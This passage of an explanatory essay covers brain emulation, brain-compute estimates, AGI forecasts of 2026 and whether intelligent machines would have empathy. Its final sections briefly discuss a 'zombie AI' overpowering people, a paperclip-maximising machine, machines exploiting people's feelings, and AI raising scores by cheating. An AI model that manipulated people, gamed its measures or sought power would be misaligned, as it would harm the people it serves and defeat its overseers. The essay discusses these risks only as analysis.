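4. **Test it.** They compare the model with recordings they held back, then connect it to a real or virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Mapping has advanced furthest. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest so far. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains.

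| Animal | Neurons in the brain | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 in the whole body | everything, first in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | everything |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

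### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 618,000 times as many as the 139,255 in a fly brain. A mouse is a useful intermediate case; it has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The gap in volume, which determines how much microscopes have to photograph, is wider. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, puts the human brain at 30 million times the size of a fly's.

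The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary projects around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. The images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

Such forecasts can change quickly. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion, nearly all of it for human proofreading. He now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. The reasons include a polymer that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light can reveal its details, coloured labels that tell neurons apart, and AI that does much of the proofreading.

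Recording a living brain is harder, because researchers have to keep it alive and can't slice it. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm, the best recordings capture about half. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best methods now manage about 20 million, and he says data rates have risen a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace, reaching 17.2 trillion would take about another 80 years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, so that nobody has to record every neuron in a human brain.

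Allen and Greaves doubted that this inference could be done, and no one can yet do it reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues also say it is unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or it may also need hormones, particular proteins and the supporting cells around the neurons. Four decades after the first map of the worm, there is still no complete emulation of it. Schons blames missing data, partly because a crawling worm twists its head too fast for anyone to track its neurons. That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a worm emulation, but Cannon's claim remains untested.

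### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled the fly's brain by giving each neuron in the connectome a simple equation, then sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons. According to Schons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. The group hadn't programmed those circuits by hand, so researchers can learn some of what a brain does from its wiring map without a theory of the whole. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and it couldn't learn, fly or court a mate.

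In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and a video of the result spread widely after its chief executive seemed to say that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a much more modest claim. The brain and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a real fly's brain. The team set some of the links between brain and body by hand, learning is largely missing, and what the virtual fly sees has little effect on what it does.

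The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejected the claim that a fruit fly had been uploaded. Its response, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, points out that the body model could already walk and groom. The brain model only switched these routines on, and a random signal might have produced equally convincing behaviour. The foundation wants researchers to check whether the neurons in a model fire as they do in the animal, regardless of how the simulated body behaves. Nobody has emulated a fly by that test, which follows from the definition of an emulation.

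Other projects are trying to simulate the human brain straight away. The most detailed attempt that Schons describes, at Fudan University in 2024, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells. In November 2026 Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, along with doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. These scans can't show individual neurons either, so the result would be a simulation rather than a neuron-by-neuron copy.

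The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls emulating a human brain "a matter of when, not if", but probably a few decades away, which is striking because Paul Allen founded the institute. Insect brains could be emulated within ten years. A human emulation would refute the idea that a theory of the brain has to come first. It would not automatically start an intelligence explosion, since, as Chalmers noted, a better copy of a brain is only a more faithful one. People could run the emulation faster or make many copies, but they would have to understand something about it to make it cleverer.

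### As much computing power as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided most of this biology by asking how powerful a computer, using its own methods, would have to be to do the brain's work. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million parts of an image ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, multiplied this by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 100 trillion instructions a second.

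The multiplication is the weak step, because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. *Robot Predictions Evolution* cites an earlier calculation that scaled by neuron count instead of size and gave only 10 trillion.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the answer. One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling, at 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Another extends Moravec's approach to other parts of the brain. The other two start from the brain's energy use and from how much its parts communicate. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

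| Estimate | Operations per second | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by neuron count | 10^13 | the brain's work, by any efficient method |
| Moravec, by size | 10^14 | the same |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 probably enough, 10^21 very probably | the brain's work, with the right software |
| Simple emulation | about 10^17 | every neuron's activity |

The last row applies Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for a mouse neuron, between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, to 86 billion neurons. On those figures, emulating a mouse brain takes about as much computing power as Moravec thought would be enough to do the work of a human brain. Copying every neuron takes a lot of computing power, and most of it may go on details that don't affect the result.

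Large data centres passed all but the highest of these figures years ago. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware wouldn't be enough without the software, and training that software takes far more computing than running it. Forecasters have used these estimates to predict when AGI will arrive, but the estimates don't show how to build it.

### What machine learning took from neuroscience

The artificial neuron came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Experiments on the visual cortex of cats later inspired networks that detect the same small features anywhere in an image, and LeCun trained such networks to read handwriting. Reinforcement learning draws heavily on psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards.

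Most of the methods that made today's systems powerful came from outside neuroscience. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how to adjust each parameter, sends precise error signals backwards through the network, and neuroscientists haven't found the brain doing this in the same form. Engineers at Google designed the transformer, the network behind most language models, to translate text efficiently on parallel chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put ordinary artificial networks at the least brain-like end of their scale for both cell types and timing, because such networks typically have one kind of neuron and don't really model time.

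Schons compares language models with aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of muscles and feathers. Engineers can build an aeroplane without explaining how a bird flies, even though Allen and Greaves were right that an anatomical diagram doesn't explain it.

Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including proofs, programs and arguments. This gave them much of human knowledge but not the brain's design, which nobody can work out from what people write.

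### Proofs without a theory of the brain

Mathematics is a hard test because the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve its open problems. Three results from 2026 bear directly on the claim that a theory of the brain must come first.

- In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).
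- The Jacobian conjecture gives a condition under which a set of polynomial formulas can always be run in reverse. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that it fails in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.
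- The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof made with AI settled it in November.

None of this required a scientific understanding of human cognition, and the developers don't fully understand their own networks either.

A defender of the claim can still say that mathematics is a special case, because a program can check the answers. Running a company, bringing up a child or choosing a research field gives slower and vaguer feedback. The results show that machines can surpass people at some intellectually hard tasks without a theory of the brain, but not that they can do so at everything.

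### What may still be missing

LeCun argues that present systems lack important parts of intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a machine needs far more practice. He answered that the teenager already has a model of how the physical world works, and can foresee without trying it that taking a bend too fast will end badly. LeCun wants to train networks to predict an abstract representation of what will happen next, without every detail of the scene.

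Other critics emphasise continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, as people do at work. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it, so it can use what it reads during a task but doesn't permanently learn from it. Written notes and longer working memories help, but a model that has to reread its notes for each task is still at a disadvantage. A related weakness is that models usually need many examples to build a lasting skill, though they can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

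These gaps are serious, but closing them doesn't require understanding the brain first. Brains prove that the missing abilities are possible and may offer clues to building them, but engineers could also get there by trial and error, as they did with many of the abilities AI systems already have. LeCun's own proposal is a design for a neural network, which researchers can test without a full explanation of the brain.

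AI may not need all of these abilities to speed up its own development. A model of how cars skid, for example, would do little to help improve a training algorithm. Continual learning probably matters more, since researchers learn from months of failed experiments. The agents that stalled in METR's NanoGPT trial behaved as if they weren't building up experience, though the trial didn't test whether that was the cause.

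Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks the ability of digital systems to share what they learn may outweigh such weaknesses. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports his explanation from a conference in Las Vegas. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network and train each one on different data. Each copy computes changes to its parameters. Because all the copies start with the same parameters, the developers can average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from the data given to the others. Hinton said that if people could do this, each of them could take a different course and "we'd all know what everybody learned."

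Brains can't share knowledge this way because no two have the same wiring. A connection that changes in a teacher's brain has no counterpart in a pupil's, so the teacher has to put the lesson into words and the pupil has to learn it for themselves.

Copies of a network can make up for slow learning by pooling what they learn, when there is plenty of data. Suppose a network needs a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn a skill. If a thousand copies each study a different thousandth of the examples at a person's pace and pool what they learn, they will all have the skill in the time the person takes. Pooling helps much less when the examples don't exist, as with a new disease or an experiment nobody has tried. It also works only while the parameters can change, so millions of copies working with fixed parameters learn nothing lasting from one another until their developer trains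 the next model.

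## When do researchers expect it, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century, but few are for a singularity itself. Researchers usually try to date a prerequisite, such as AI that can do AI research without human help. They disagree about how soon these prerequisites will arrive and how quickly a singularity would follow. Most groups of forecasters have moved their dates earlier in recent years because AI improved faster than they expected.

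### Which event do the dates refer to?

The full automation of AI research is usually the earliest event. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its version the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

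*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, though superintelligence usually means beating them by a wide margin. Kurzweil's singularity goes further still, since it includes people merging with the machines.

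Nobody knows how far apart these events are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the later ones to follow quickly, because a company could use AI systems that do research to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who predict later dates usually reject this reasoning because they think an AI that had mastered AI research would still need data from other fields, which might be slow to collect.

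Even AI that could do every job would take time to change the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, distinguishes between when AI can do something, when organisations put it to use, and when society changes as a result. Two people can agree on when AI will be capable of something and still differ by decades on when it will change society.

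### Forecasts that have come due

I. J. Good wrongly guessed at first that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in 1978. By 1965 he said only that such a machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists that forecast among many others. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, thought in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1988 Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computers kept getting faster, as Moravec assumed, but the software for humanlike abilities didn't arrive with them.

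These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show how often forecasters are wrong, because the archive includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open. Someone who was too pessimistic about AI wouldn't appear in it.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that could still prove right. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, and he has kept both dates. In 2005, most AI researchers considered them wildly optimistic. The founder of DeepMind now expects AGI at about the time Kurzweil predicted, and several forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human experts before 2030.

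### What the surveys found

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 people, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run larger surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that the 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. The group has since published a newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words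 "sooner than we thought".

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when the same would be true of every occupation. The first group gave even odds by 2047, and the second by 2116, 69 years later. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, so the two dates can't both reflect what AI researchers believe. Some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, though the question was about what would be possible.

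Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. The survey asked some people for the year when an event would become 50% likely, and others how likely it would be by a given year. Sarma and colleagues say that this kind of difference in framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The published dates also depend on the statistical method. Each respondent gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts must fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that there are several reasonable ways to do each. His analysis gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a 55-year range that a single median date does not show.

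Forecasts also depend on who is asked, and people who volunteer to forecast AI progress are more likely than most to expect a lot of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who had forecast that year's developments. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before the even-odds date in the 2023 survey.

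### Have forecasters been too slow or too fast?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions, including ones on climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

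The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of that kind was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked an easier question, whether AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and the median expert gave a 60% chance. In September 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the seven, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

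Todd, who writes about AI and careers, also scored his own forecasts. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. He expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

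He gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure it would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A low score tends to grow by a constant factor rather than a constant amount, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% will become 20%, not 12%.

Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict METR's time horizon at 80% reliability for the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

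The leaders of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes people during 2027, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75%. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earned at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

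Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd counts that as correct. So people have underestimated how quickly AI would master tests, but that doesn't mean they have underestimated how soon it would transform society. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. Sarma and colleagues consider this lack of forecasts that can be scored one of the field's main weaknesses.

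### The forecasts of 2026

Jack Clark of Anthropic makes one of the most detailed cases for an early date in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, a view he calls reluctant. He relies on trends across many tests. On one that uses real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. The length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours. AI was weaker at improving small language models through extra training, achieving about half the gain that human researchers had.

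Clark didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubted that it would have to, because most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. No AI insight in ten years had replaced move 37, from AlphaGo's 2016 Go match, as the standard example of AI creativity, and he took this as weak evidence that AI isn't creative. He wrote that in May, before most of the year's mathematical results, which are better examples.

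OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives similar dates. He predicts an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028 (Lermen, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, 2026). At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

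In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought forward his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030. Two weeks later he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises the estimates they gave.

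| Forecaster | Month | Event | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | March | fully automated research system | by 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | AGI | median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | AGI | median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Clark | May | AI research without humans | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
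| Hassabis | October | AGI | within two to three years |
| Legg | November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
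| Patel | November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November | intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | the same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | full automation | median 2040 |

The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that AGI would then come by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by that year. The experts' other answers suggest that the chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. The panel also answered in the spring, before AI had solved a Millennium problem and before METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This may explain some of the gap between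 the panel's forecasts and those made in November.

### How one group moved its date

The AI Futures Project's published revisions show how much a forecast can depend on a few judgements. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected that late 2029 would bring an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026 he moved the date to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

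He changed two assumptions about METR's measure of task length. He now assumed that the length doubled every four months rather than every five and a half, and that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year rather than three. Suppose that AI could manage 1.5-hour tasks in April 2026, which was METR's figure for 80% reliability, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. If the doubling is steady, the two changes bring the date when AI would reach the target forward by two years, from late 2031 to late 2029. The group's actual model gives earlier dates because the doubling itself can speed up.

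In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. After METR's report on Anthropic came out, the group calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November.

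Lifland and colleagues extended the new figures in several ways. Staff members' estimates of their own productivity, extended at the same exponential rate, pointed to a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated pointed to late 2027. Lifland and colleagues also ran their existing model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This date deserves the least trust, because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed badly. When they also required the runs to match a much smaller acceleration in May, the date moved later.

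Tadepalli thinks the group overreacted. METR had found that faster growth in computing power for training explained little of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli considers extra computing power for experiments a likely cause. If he is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration, and the trend will depend more on how many chips Anthropic can buy. He also objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which does not show whether superintelligence would follow.

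### Patel and Erdil

Patel and Erdil take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. In November, Erdil expected that within a year AI would be able to beat any game on the Steam video game store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he gave only a 10–20% chance that AI would set off a runaway improvement in software within three years.

The dispute is about what happens if the number of chips and the amount of real-world data stay roughly fixed. In one scenario, AI uses these resources so much more efficiently that the loop continues through many orders of magnitude and delivers something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. His median of 2040 for full automation, which means a 50% chance by then, fits this view. If an explosion before 2029 led quickly to full automation, it would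 account for 20 of those 50 percentage points, and slower progress over the following decade or so would account for the other 30.

Patel bases his argument on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI had solved a Millennium problem. Toby Ord objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without those abilities. He also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mainly wants methods that work and doesn't need a deep theory of why they do.

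His example is the transformer, which researchers published in 2017, although several of its ingredients were already known. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. If so, an AI that patiently tried combinations of known ideas might have found it. This supports Patel's claim that much of the progress in AI doesn't need genius. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have recognised the right combination, because Douglas already knows which one worked.

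### Does success in checkable tasks carry over?

Patel's argument depends on AI research being easy to check, like a mathematical proof. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and models with lower error have usually been more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests further tests, such as how quickly an AI learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

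A critic, Cindy Wu, answered that choosing the measure takes most of the work. Someone has to turn a vague aim, such as good judgement, into a score that AI can't raise by cheating, and then find data to train on. Patel replied that improvements in AI tend to spread to other tasks. Engineers built the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other things.

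He also commissioned a study of what had improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and AI-generated text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law. That answers part of Wu's objection, but the study covers only the first stage. Developers most need a way to tell good work from bad in the later stages, when models practise on tasks.

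Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't do his video editor's job. He expects the gap to close because GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he thinks automated research could produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts could accept that comparison but question whether so much progress would fit into a year. Checking a proof takes little computing power, but testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks. AI could therefore make slower progress in research than in mathematics, even if it were equally good at both.

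### Do forecasters believe what suits them?

AI companies need investors, and predicting an early date for AGI helps attract them. Lermen advises reading the companies' public statements with that in mind. An early date also helps people who want governments to act. Lifland and colleagues use their early forecast to call for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development.

However, a forecaster's interests are a poor guide to their accuracy. Company leaders had the clearest motive to exaggerate, yet their forecasts of the last 18 months came closer than those of superforecasters, who had no such motive. The leaders may have known more, since they see unreleased models months before anyone else. Erdil works for one of the leading companies but gives a much later date than Patel, who doesn't.

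Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Many are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so much doubt about the future of AI would remain even if they all agreed.

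## Would a truly intelligent machine have empathy?

A machine that surpassed people would probably understand human feelings very well, but its intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee that it cared about them. Some writers disagree. They think real intelligence brings empathy with it, so a machine wiser than us would also be kinder, and people would have much less to fear from a singularity.

Empathy can mean understanding what somebody else feels and why, which is called cognitive empathy, or sharing the feeling or caring about it, which is called affective empathy. A good poker player uses cognitive empathy to win money from nervous opponents. A toddler who cries because another child is crying has affective empathy but hardly understands what is wrong. For the people around a machine, what would matter most is whether it cared about them. If the machine reliably acted for their good, they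 would be safe with it whether or not it felt anything.

The essay *Solace* claims that ethics is among the abilities that emerge with greater intelligence, and expects "systems that naturally care about our wellbeing". More cautiously, *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way of measuring minds that "tightly links intelligence and compassion". People have argued for such a link based on the definition of intelligence, its origins in care and social life, and the power of reason to discover what is right.

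### Is understanding other minds part of intelligence?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that intelligence is largely social. In an essay on language models, he wrote that much of what we consider intelligence "requires a theory of mind", meaning the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In a later book, as summarised by MindBlog (2026), he adds that social animals model one another, and because each is also being modelled, it eventually models itself as others might. On this account, understanding yourself and understanding other people depend on the same mechanisms.

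The argument fits language models fairly well. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, recalls that nobody expected real AI to come from just training an excellent next-word predictor. But predicting the next word often requires predicting how a person will act. Suppose a story has Anna planning a surprise party for Ben, and Ben finds a receipt for forty balloons. A model will predict Anna's next line better if it keeps track of what Ben knows and what Anna is afraid he has guessed. Training on millions of such passages rewards a model for tracking this correctly, so some cognitive empathy should come as a by-product.

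Not every kind of intelligence requires empathy. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players at Go without learning anything about people. But many of the tasks that AGI would have to master involve dealing with people, and an AI that couldn't tell when a customer was angry wouldn't qualify as AGI.

However, this argument supports only cognitive empathy. The better a con artist understands what a lonely pensioner wants to hear, the more he can steal. The same understanding would be useful to a machine with bad or merely indifferent goals.

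Some people think a deep enough understanding of others would have to include caring, and Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) discusses this possibility. A commenter, Gordon Worley, objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would model others as humans do, by reusing the machinery they use to model themselves. If it used separate machinery, he saw no reason to expect empathy. The reply distinguished "full-spectrum" intelligence from causal power and accepted that a "zombie AI" could take over the world. This keeps the link between intelligence and benevolence but makes it much less reassuring, because a machine that lacked empathy, and so fell short of full-spectrum intelligence, could still overpower people.

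### Did intelligence grow out of care?

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, by Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues, starts from what living things try to achieve. It defines "stress" as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be for an agent, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue that relief. It compares minds by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar concentration around it. A dog has wider concerns, but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work towards goals that lie beyond their own lifetimes.

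Their best example of care spreading from one individual to others comes from cells. Neighbouring cells in a body can join through channels that let molecules pass directly between them. If one cell is injured, calcium may spread into the others. Nothing in the calcium shows which cell was injured, so the group responds to the injury as its own. A cell also can't harm its neighbour without suffering the effects within seconds. The cells are still selfish, but the self they serve is now the whole group.

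People have no such connection with AI systems. The nearest equivalent in AI is the one Hinton described, in which thousands of copies of a network pool what they learn, but that connects the copies only to one another.

The claim that a smarter machine would be kinder also depends on intelligence leading to care, whereas Doctor and colleagues argue that wider care leads to greater intelligence. Their model is the bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to gain complete knowledge to help every sentient being. They doubt that the pursuit of knowledge would widen care in the same way, because someone who vowed only to know everything would have no explicit drive to change anything.

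They suggest that care may be necessary for superintelligence to develop, but by "care" they mean spending energy to try to achieve something. In that sense, a machine devoted to making paperclips would care about paperclips on a very large scale.

Doctor and colleagues consider a similar case. Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, wants all beings to go on suffering, so his concern reaches as far as the bodhisattva's. They answer that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which takes much less measuring and changing than helping everybody. That may be true of Māra, but a machine that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would have to change practically everything in it, so their answer doesn't cover the kind of machine people worry about.

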